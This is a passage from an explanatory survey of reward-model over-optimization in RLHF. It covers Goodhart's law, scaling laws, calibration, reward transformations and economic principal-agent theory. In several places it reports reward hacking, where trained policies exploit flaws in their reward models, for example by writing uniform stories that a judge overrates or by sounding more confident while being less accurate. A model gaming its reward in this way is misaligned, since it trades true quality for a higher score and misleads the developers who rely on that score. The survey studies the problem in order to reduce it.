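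Training can make this problem worse than sampling does. Each time the policy writes a flawed response that the reward model scores highly, training makes similar responses more likely, so a rare error can become common. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. It can happen without anyone knowingly manipulating the score.

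### Measuring over-optimization

The last column of the table rises and then falls as selection increases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimized policies against those models. The gold score rose at first and later leveled off or fell, even as the score used for training kept rising.

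With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning was approximately

gold score gained = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and on how much data it was trained on. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4. It is back to zero at about 55, and any further optimization leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

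The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies' answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop this rate from falling and may have made the decline worse.

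Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt.

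The formula combines two limits. First, a policy within K of its starting point can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. Choosing the best of 100 responses gives a K of about 3.6 and a limit of 2.7σ, close to the 2.5σ that a perfect reward model achieves. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others, so on average the policy can't do better than the best suitable response among those 2M.

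Allowing more divergence than about log(pM) therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. The logarithm also means that further gains from a more accurate reward model require much more data. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n sampling to find the highest gold score each could reach. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. For their smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or with trained policies.

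Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

### More accurate judges, worse stories

Many reward models are now language models that read two responses and write a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that give a verdict immediately with judges that reason first. They trained a large gold judge on readers' votes for short stories on Reddit, trained smaller judges to agree with it, and used the smaller judges to train story-writing policies.

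The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered immediately, at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy at its peak, according to the gold judge. Across all eight, their policies led by an average of 126 Elo points, which normally means winning about two-thirds of the time. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

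Training a judge for longer could have the same effect. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

Human readers may not agree with these rankings. The gold judge also answers immediately, so it may share the preferences of the judges that came out ahead. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies and chose the story from the immediate judges' group 42 times, which is close to chance. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly, which suggests that the policy had exploited the gold judge too.

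In the study, better judges did help in some cases. Among the judges that answered immediately, larger ones trained better policies, even when they were already larger than the policy. Over-optimization did not appear in every run. In a separate test with one of these judges, weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model generally raised the gold rating, and the weakest penalty gave the best result.

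So far, only theory addresses how bad the decline could become for much more capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes produces a worse result than if it had acted at random. A robot with an untrained controller just falls over, but an extremely capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to increase that function's value.

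To make a highly capable agent safe, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. The argument depends on the assumptions that nearly all the outcomes the agent could bring about are about equally worthless, and that nobody revises the score it optimizes along the way. Under those assumptions, a modest gain in the reward model's accuracy would give little protection.

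### Removing one bias can feed another

Developers who notice that a policy exploits a flaw usually try to remove it. Length is the standard example, because many reward models score longer answers higher. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a public reward model and compared runs with no per-token penalty, a moderate one and a stronger one.

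| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended, but the model became more confident and less often right. Its stated confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were correct. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have considered the penalty a success.

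Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers as well as long ones, and one way to shorten an answer is to leave out its doubts. Once length is penalized, confidence becomes the easier way to score highly. The models trained without a penalty stayed as confident and accurate as the original model, so the penalty caused the change. But the reward model's preference for confidence may not be the whole reason, because a model that writes less may also have less room to work out an answer.

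The researchers prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out such a substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same test responses, and vary only the starting policy. In one case the correction works as intended. In another it works but also shifts the policy toward a second bias, in a third it shifts the policy without improving it, and in the last it makes the policy worse. Every score computable from the test responses is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward.

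Researchers can distinguish the cases by training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring both true quality and the other suspected biases in the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that came with all of this evidence. They re-examined one that had reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to a set of prompts. Within single prompts, which is the comparison that matters for best-of-n sampling, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. In three of those four, the length bias was stronger than it had been before the correction, regardless of its original direction.

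Even this more thorough check covers only the biases that someone thought to measure, and the policy may have moved toward a different one.

### Training against the policy that will exploit the model

A designer could let an optimizer look for flaws instead of correcting them one at a time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) develops this idea for simulators, the learned models of an environment in which developers train robots and other agents. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still contain one wrong transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly.

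They treat training as a game between two players. One chooses a policy π to make the simulator's error as large as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator to make that largest error small:

min over simulators, max over policies: |true value of π − value of π in the simulator|.

They show that searching for the most damaging policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for each step is an estimate of the simulator's error there. The policies this search finds show where to collect more data. In their experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for the agent's decisions. Policies trained entirely in simulation then performed nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible ones.

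Dann and colleagues propose the same approach for reward hacking in RLHF. The goal is still an accurate estimate, as the estimate view requires, but the optimizer determines where the estimate has to be accurate. The main obstacle is probably the human effort needed to find the errors. A simulator's errors show up when the policy runs in the real environment, but a reward model's errors show up only when people judge the exploiting policy's responses, and people may not recognize a persuasive bad answer.

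Razin and colleagues took a simple step in this direction with five learned reward models. Training on the policy's own responses for every prompt, instead of the public dataset's, raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. It also lowered accuracy on the dataset's responses from 76.2% to 63.0%, so a leaderboard built from such a dataset would have ranked the model trained on the policy's responses last of the five.

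## Should reward scores be calibrated, or reshaped for the optimizer?

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry model determines how large the gap should be. If people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, A should lead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If they prefer it 99% of the time, A should lead by about 4.6 points.

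A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Among all the pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of being chosen, people should choose the first response 70% of the time. A calibrated reward model is better than one that only ranks responses correctly if the scores are meant to estimate preferences. But if the scores are treated as incentives, the gaps between them control how far training moves the policy, and the designer may change them at will.

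### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. A tester sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability and adds up, over all bins,

(share of pairs in the bin) × |observed win rate − average predicted probability|.

Suppose a reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred in half the pairs and a 90% chance in the other half, and the first response is actually preferred in 70% of the first half and 80% of the second. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Preference datasets normally store the preferred response first, which would make the observed rate 100% in every group. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore counts each pair in both orders.

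A reward model can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged but turns a predicted 70% into 99.98%. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for training. Calibration is also measured on average, so a model that predicts 70% for a group of pairs is calibrated even if the true preference rate is 60% for half of them and 80% for the rest.

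In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their reward models for helpfulness were well calibrated, and that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. More recently, *RewardUQ* found calibration errors below 0.1 on the original RewardBench for reward models built on two small Qwen3 models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 0.27 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 0.05 for the best of its own reward models. These two errors are for grading single responses as bad, normal or good rather than comparing pairs, so they aren't comparable with those from *RewardUQ*.

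*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but not always. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in the latter two areas because a small slip can ruin an answer. Since the benchmark has one correct response per question, it can test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but not whether a predicted 70% matches a 70/30 split of opinion.

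Neither *RewardUQ* nor Thies and colleagues trained policies with the reward models they tested, so their results do not show whether better calibration leads to better behavior.

### A free constant for every prompt

Calibration determines only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves those differences unchanged, and the constant can vary by prompt. A reward model could therefore add five points to every answer about cooking and subtract five from every answer about law, and it would predict people's choices equally well.

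A single reward score cannot be read as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that developers who want to block responses below some score, or pass hard questions to a different model, must first convert scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues advise developers either to normalize the scores or to use them only for comparisons.

The constants are harmless while an algorithm only compares responses to the same prompt, but they matter once a developer applies a curved function to the scores, as in several of the proposals below.

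### How a gap in scores becomes behavior

Training with a KL penalty has an optimum that can be written down exactly. For one prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the training objective gives

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy has no influence on β log Z. The remaining divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. For two responses, this means

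π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and people prefer A 70% of the time, so the calibrated reward gap is 0.85. With β = 1, the odds of A become 7 to 3, and the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, the same rate at which people prefer it. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and the policy gives A 99.98% of the time. If the developer keeps β at 0.1 but uses the win probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 as the rewards, the policy gives A 98.2% of the time.

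The ranking is the same in all three cases, and best-of-n sampling would behave identically. But a user would see B three times in ten with the first policy, almost never with the second, and about once in 55 answers with the third.

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model therefore produces a policy that reflects people's preferences in proportion only if β is 1. Developers often use much smaller values. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) used values from 0.01 to 0.09 in its experiments. At β = 0.1, a 52% preference for A makes the policy choose A about 70% of the time. Training runs may stop well short of the optimum, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

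### Near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to using Bradley–Terry scores as rewards, even when the scores are well calibrated. These scores are log-odds, so a response gains about as much by raising its win rate from 99% to 99.6% as by raising it from 50% to 70%. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the calibrated difference between their scores is infinite, and the optimal policy never gives B, however large the KL penalty's weight β is. The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from errors in the scores, but it has the least effect where the scores are most extreme.

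A small sample can make a preference look unanimous when it isn't. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and the developer asks three of them. There is a 51% chance that all three choose A. If they do, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, has an optimum that never gives B. Standard RLHF is less vulnerable because reward models don't fit such data exactly and settle on a moderate gap between the rewards for A and B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the policy near the reference model. The example can also support the view that rewards should estimate preferences, since a moderate gap fits the three answers worse but is closer to the true 80%.

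Their own method, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), uses a win rate as the reward, which is the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from a chosen sampling policy. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and that policy gives each equally often. A is then compared with itself half the time and earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6, while B earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, the trained policy gives A 88.1% of the time. If everyone preferred A, it would give A 99.3% of the time, so the penalty would still keep some probability on B.

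IPO doesn't need a reward model. For each recorded comparison, it minimizes a loss that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes as the square of

log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2β).

With β = 0.1, IPO pulls the log-odds of A toward 5 for every comparison that A wins and toward −5 for every comparison that B wins. If A wins 70 comparisons and B wins 30, the average is 2, which again gives A a probability of 88.1%. When all the recorded comparisons agree, DPO has no such target and pushes the log-odds without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that IPO did better than DPO on small artificial problems.

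A drawback is that a win rate depends on the opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's optimum as a function of the sampling policy. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. B has the higher win rate if most comparisons are against C, but A has the higher win rate if most are against B. No Bradley–Terry reward model can fit all three percentages. IPO can represent them, but its objective then depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare.

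### Good enough, and no better

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what the trained policy should do. They call a response "good" if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. The policy should then produce the responses that the reference model would give, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a response is proportional to

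π_ref(y) × P(y is good).

Comparing this with the optimum above shows that, with β = 1, the reward has to be the logarithm of P(y is good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is

log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference response.

This function is nearly a straight line for responses far below the reference and nearly flat for responses far above it. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores raises the odds of the second over the first by a factor of 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed scores. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

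Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. For harmlessness, the reference response was a variation of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward led to more wins than the raw reward, as judged by two other models. Policies trained with the transformed reward also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

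In an ablation, subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the closed-form optimum predicts, because the reference score is constant for each prompt and cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than no transformation. Without the subtraction, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward scores determines where the curve flattens, so it may flatten at mediocre responses for one prompt but still be steep at the best responses for another.

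Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the win probability itself instead of its logarithm:

sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

averaged over several reference responses if the developer has them. (Unlike potential-based shaping, this changes which policy is optimal.) They call the method Preference As Reward and give three reasons for it. A bounded reward is easier for PPO's value estimates to predict. The curve is steepest at zero, where a policy that starts as the reference model begins, and flattens as the policy improves. And subtracting a reference score removes the constants that make some prompts score higher than others regardless of the response.

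The tests used Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the method's win rate beat those of competing methods, including the log-sigmoid, by at least five percentage points. One reference response per prompt was enough. A version that subtracted the reference score but had no bound did much worse.

Fu and colleagues also checked calibration during training. They compared the reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answer beats the reference answer with how often the judge preferred the policy's answer. The two agreed at first, but the judged win rate fell sharply once the predicted probability passed about 0.8. The reward model was roughly calibrated for the answers the policy gave early on and badly overconfident about those it learned to give later. A calibration test on held-out pairs would not have revealed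 this overconfidence.

The log-sigmoid is much steeper than the sigmoid for bad responses. Improving a response from four points below the reference to three points below raises the log-sigmoid by 0.97 and the sigmoid by only 0.03. When all of the policy's answers to a prompt are far worse than the reference, the sigmoid therefore leaves little reward variance to learn from.

### Rewards for a particular sampling method

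Balashankar and colleagues go furthest in fitting the reward to the optimizer. A policy trained to write one good response isn't necessarily the best policy for best-of-n sampling, because with four samples, three poor responses do no harm if the fourth is excellent.

They prove that for any such sampling procedure, some transformation of the reward makes ordinary KL-penalized training produce the best policy for that procedure. The first of the two steps in their practical method replaces each score with its rank, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, which they estimate from 100 samples. They call this "calibration", but it doesn't match scores to human choice frequencies. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the reward model's scale or constants, and they don't show whether people prefer one response to another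 51% or 99% of the time.

The second step applies a curve chosen for the sampling method. For best-of-4, exp(10u) is a good choice, where u is the rank. Moving a response from the 90th to the 99th percentile raises its reward about 55 times as much as moving one from the 50th to the 59th. For safety, Balashankar and colleagues consider an attacker who requests many responses and keeps the most harmful. In that case −exp(−10u) works well, because it gives the most reward for improving the worst responses.

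The transformed rewards beat the best competing method by up to 3 percentage points for best-of-4 helpfulness, 8 for best-of-4 summaries, and 5 for harmlessness against the attacker. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the responses. Using the ranks without further transformation also improved single responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and did about as well as the best alternatives for summaries.

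The example with A and B shows how much the choice of reward matters when the preferences and the reference model stay the same.

| Reward | Score of A | Score of B | Policy gives A, β = 1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Bradley–Terry score | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 99.98% |
| Rank among the reference model's responses | 0.75 | 0.25 | 62% | 99.3% |
| Log-sigmoid, with B as the reference response | −0.36 | −0.69 | 58% | 96.7% |
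| IPO, or Preference As Reward with the reference model's responses | 0.6 | 0.4 | 55% | 88.1% |

IPO and Preference As Reward share a row because, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, both reward a response for its average win rate against the reference model. IPO works directly from the comparisons, while Preference As Reward uses a reward model. If people preferred A 99% of the time instead of 70%, every row would change except the one for ranks.

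### When calibration matters

There is a good argument that calibration doesn't help an optimizer. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. In KL-penalized training, making the scores ten times larger has the same effect as making β ten times smaller, and developers usually choose β by trying several values, which can compensate for a wrong scale. GRPO removes the scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If a group contains one response A and one response B, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether people prefer A 51% or 99% of the time.

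This argument assumes that the scores are off by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a reward model's score gaps are correct for questions about cooking but three times too large for medicine. With β = 1, a 70% preference for an answer then produces a policy that chooses it 70% of the time in cooking and 93% of the time in medicine, and no single β corrects both. GRPO's normalization prevents this problem, but only by treating slight and strong preferences alike.

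Calibration matters more when a developer adds up the scores of several reward models. Doubling one model's scores doubles its weight in the sum, and no choice of β can undo that.

Even with calibrated scores, a plain sum may not be what the developer wants. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example with two goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both goals. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw scores, relative to the reference, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training would not favor either. The log-sigmoid scores add up to the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both goals. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other.

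This calculation assumes that the two judgments are independent for a given response. It also needs calibrated scores, so that the sigmoids are the probabilities it multiplies. In experiments with both goals, the transformed sum did much better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, in both best-of-n sampling and training.

*Detecting uncertainty.* Some developers train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the score is unreliable. They can then lower the reward wherever the models disagree, which discourages the policy from exploiting any one model's errors. But because of the free constants, two reward models can predict the same probability for every pair while one scores all responses to a certain prompt five points higher than the other. The standard deviation of their scores would then suggest great uncertainty where there is none. *RewardUQ* therefore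 adds a training term that keeps each model's scores centered near zero, and describes this as a crucial step that developers often overlook.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, train a single reward model instead of several. It produces a probability distribution over scores, built from a small number of factors that can only add to the score. They report that it substantially reduced over-optimization and was less affected by features such as length.

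People who compare responses often disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two well-known projects. They argue that a model whose advice informs decisions should reproduce these splits in opinion. For example, a restaurant chain choosing a new dish needs to know whether its customers favor the vegan option 90 to 10 or oppose it 80 to 20.

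Standard training doesn't match people's preference rates, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose people prefer response A 70% of the time and β = 1. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the trained policy gives it 95% of the time. If the reference model gives A 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 21% of the time. As β shrinks, the probability of the less popular response approaches zero, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*. Stopping training early can't fully solve the problem, because the optimum itself is biased.

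Their solution, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each response. On average, this bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)),

which gives A 70% of the time regardless of the reference model. Calibration is indispensable here, because there is no longer a β to compensate for scores on the wrong scale.

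A bonus for variety could reward nonsense, so Xiao and colleagues restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with their method, and for OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

When applied to text, the formula gives an answer more total probability if it can be worded in more ways. Suppose B has three equally good wordings, and people prefer A to each of them 70% of the time. The weights are 7/3 for A and 1 for each wording of B, so the policy gives A only 44% of the time instead of 70%. A reference model that divides B's probability among the three wordings would avoid this, which is one reason to keep the KL penalty.

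Thies and colleagues describe another approach, from Halpern and colleagues in 2025, which trains a group of reward functions whose combined predictions match the spread of people's answers. In the simplest case, if 70% of people prefer A, seven out of ten functions score A higher. Each function can represent a consistent point of view, which an average score of 0.85 in A's favor does not.

Calibration alone can't determine whether a policy should produce responses in the predicted proportions. A prediction of 70% for A over B may mean that 70% of people prefer A, or that everyone would agree and the reward model assigns a 70% probability to their choosing A. If A and B are recipes, giving B to some users may be reasonable. If they are answers to a factual question that 30% of labelers get wrong, a policy that matches the labelers' preferences will give the wrong answer 30% of the time.

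## What does incentive theory say about scoring something that responds to the score?

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to write answers that the reward model overrated. Economists have long studied measures that change the behavior they are supposed to measure. For example, school tests change what teachers teach, and credit scores change how people borrow.

Economists usually start from the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee, who has different interests. The principal can't see everything the agent does or knows, so the contract has to tie the agent's pay to something observable, such as sales. Economists call the problem *moral hazard* when the principal can't observe the agent's actions, and *adverse selection* when the agent has private information, such as how hard the task is.

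*Mechanism design* is the more general study of how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Auctions are one example. Another is a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

Most of this work assumes the incentive view, since nobody expects a sales commission to accurately estimate what a salesperson is worth. But one result below concerns a designer who wants only an accurate estimate and still has to consider incentives to get one.

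### When part of the job is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between tested and untested skills. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The teacher then chooses the efforts that maximize pay minus the personal cost of the work. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for the school is

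α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more tested teaching, and B₂ is the value of a little more untested teaching. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, from the teacher's cost function, is the amount of untested teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of tested teaching.

Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit and the ratio is 0.6. The best bonus is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, less than half of what tested teaching is worth. If untested teaching is instead worth 2 per unit, the formula gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the school would do best to penalize high test scores. That is impractical because a teacher could easily lower the scores on purpose, so the best workable bonus may be zero. The ratio can also be negative, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach the rest. The bonus should then be higher than what tested teaching is worth.

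In Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured part, and that the contractor cares only about the total amount of work. Then a fixed wage is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

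For example, suppose the contractor is happy to work 40 hours, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer one split to another and agrees to the homeowner's request for 20 hours of each, so the value is 400. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends all 40 hours on speed and the value falls to zero.

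The proposition depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people enjoy working up to some limit. Economic models typically assume that an agent does nothing without incentive pay. If that were true of the contractor, a fixed wage would produce neither speed nor care.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for the theory in fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King own about 30% of their restaurants and franchise the rest. Franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive for sales or profit. Their explanation is that franchisees can have strong incentives to sell because they also own the restaurant and lose money if they neglect it, whereas a manager with the same incentives would have little reason to look after the chain's property. The pattern doesn't rule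 out other explanations.

They also suggest two remedies besides weaker bonuses. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and give strong incentives only in the first. Or the employer can restrict what the agent may do, since forbidding a distraction works much like paying the agent to avoid it.

### Giving a score less weight than it deserves

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) considers a designer who wants only accuracy. For example, the designer of a search engine wants to rank websites by relevance, but some site owners are better than others at adjusting their pages to rank higher.

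Each website has a true quality q and a gaming ability g, neither of which the designer can see. The designer multiplies the observed score by a weight w to get the site's grade. Owners put more effort into gaming the score when more depends on it, so

observed score = q + w · g.

(The full model includes a number for how easy the score is to manipulate, which is 1 here.) Let q and g be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The grade differs from the true quality by

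w(q + w · g) − q = −(1 − w)q + w²g,

and its average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences in quality too little weight. The second is the error from gaming, which grows quickly with w because a higher weight encourages more gaming and also makes the gaming count for more.

A designer who collects data before anyone has a reason to game the score will find that the score equals true quality, and will set w to 1. Once the owners respond, the average error is 1, the same as if the designer had ignored the score and given every website the same grade.

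The designer may then collect new data and estimate the weight again. When the weight in use is w, the best statistical estimate is 1/(1 + w²). A weight of 1 therefore gives an estimate of 0.5. Owners game the score less at that lower weight, so the next estimate is 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The estimates settle at 0.68, where the new estimate equals the weight in use and the error is 0.32.

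A designer who commits to a weight of 0.59 reduces the error further, to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower than the self-consistent weight whenever the latter is positive. Their formula splits the loss into two parts.

| Weight | Error even with the best use of the data | Extra error from the weight chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
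| 0.59 (commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (self-consistent) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (ignore the gaming) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At 0.68, the designer makes the best use of rather poor data. Lowering the weight slightly improves the data right away and at first does almost no harm, because the new weight is still close to the best one for the original data. Lowering it below 0.59 would improve the data further, but not enough to make up for using the data increasingly badly.

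The designer must commit to the weight of 0.59 because they will be tempted to raise it. At that weight, the data are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, but a designer who gives in will see more gaming and end up back at 0.68. Competition can also push the weight up. A college that gave test scores less weight than the data justified would lose out to other colleges, so Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to rely on test scores too heavily.

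In this example, commitment lowers the error by only about 9%, and most of the improvement over the naive weight comes from re-estimating. If quality and gaming ability are independent, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the self-consistent one. The gain from commitment can be much larger if low-quality websites are better at gaming the score than high-quality ones. In an extreme case, the self-consistent weight is barely more accurate than ignoring the score, while commitment is almost perfectly accurate.

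Frankel and Kartik trace the loss of information to differences in how strongly agents respond. If every agent gamed the score by the same amount, the designer could subtract it. The advice reverses if the designer values gaming ability enough. A college, for example, might value the ability to study for a test because it also helps in later courses. In the worked case, the best weight rises above the self-consistent one once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure. A designer who wants to encourage effort may also need a higher weight, even if it makes the grades less accurate.

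This result is awkward for a defender of the estimate view. The designer wants only an accurate estimate, yet the rule that best fits the current data does not lead to the most accurate grades.

### Choosing a score for the effort it produces

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) point out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that some responses to a score are what the designer wants. For example, a student who responds to an exam by studying has not gamed it. Frankel and Kartik, by contrast, treat every response to the score as waste.

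In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. The student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework from the internet. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each, so studying is never the quickest way to raise either score. If each extra hour always adds the same amount, its effect on the final grade depends on the weights of the test and homework as follows.

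| Test's share of the grade | Hour of studying | Hour of cheating | Hour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

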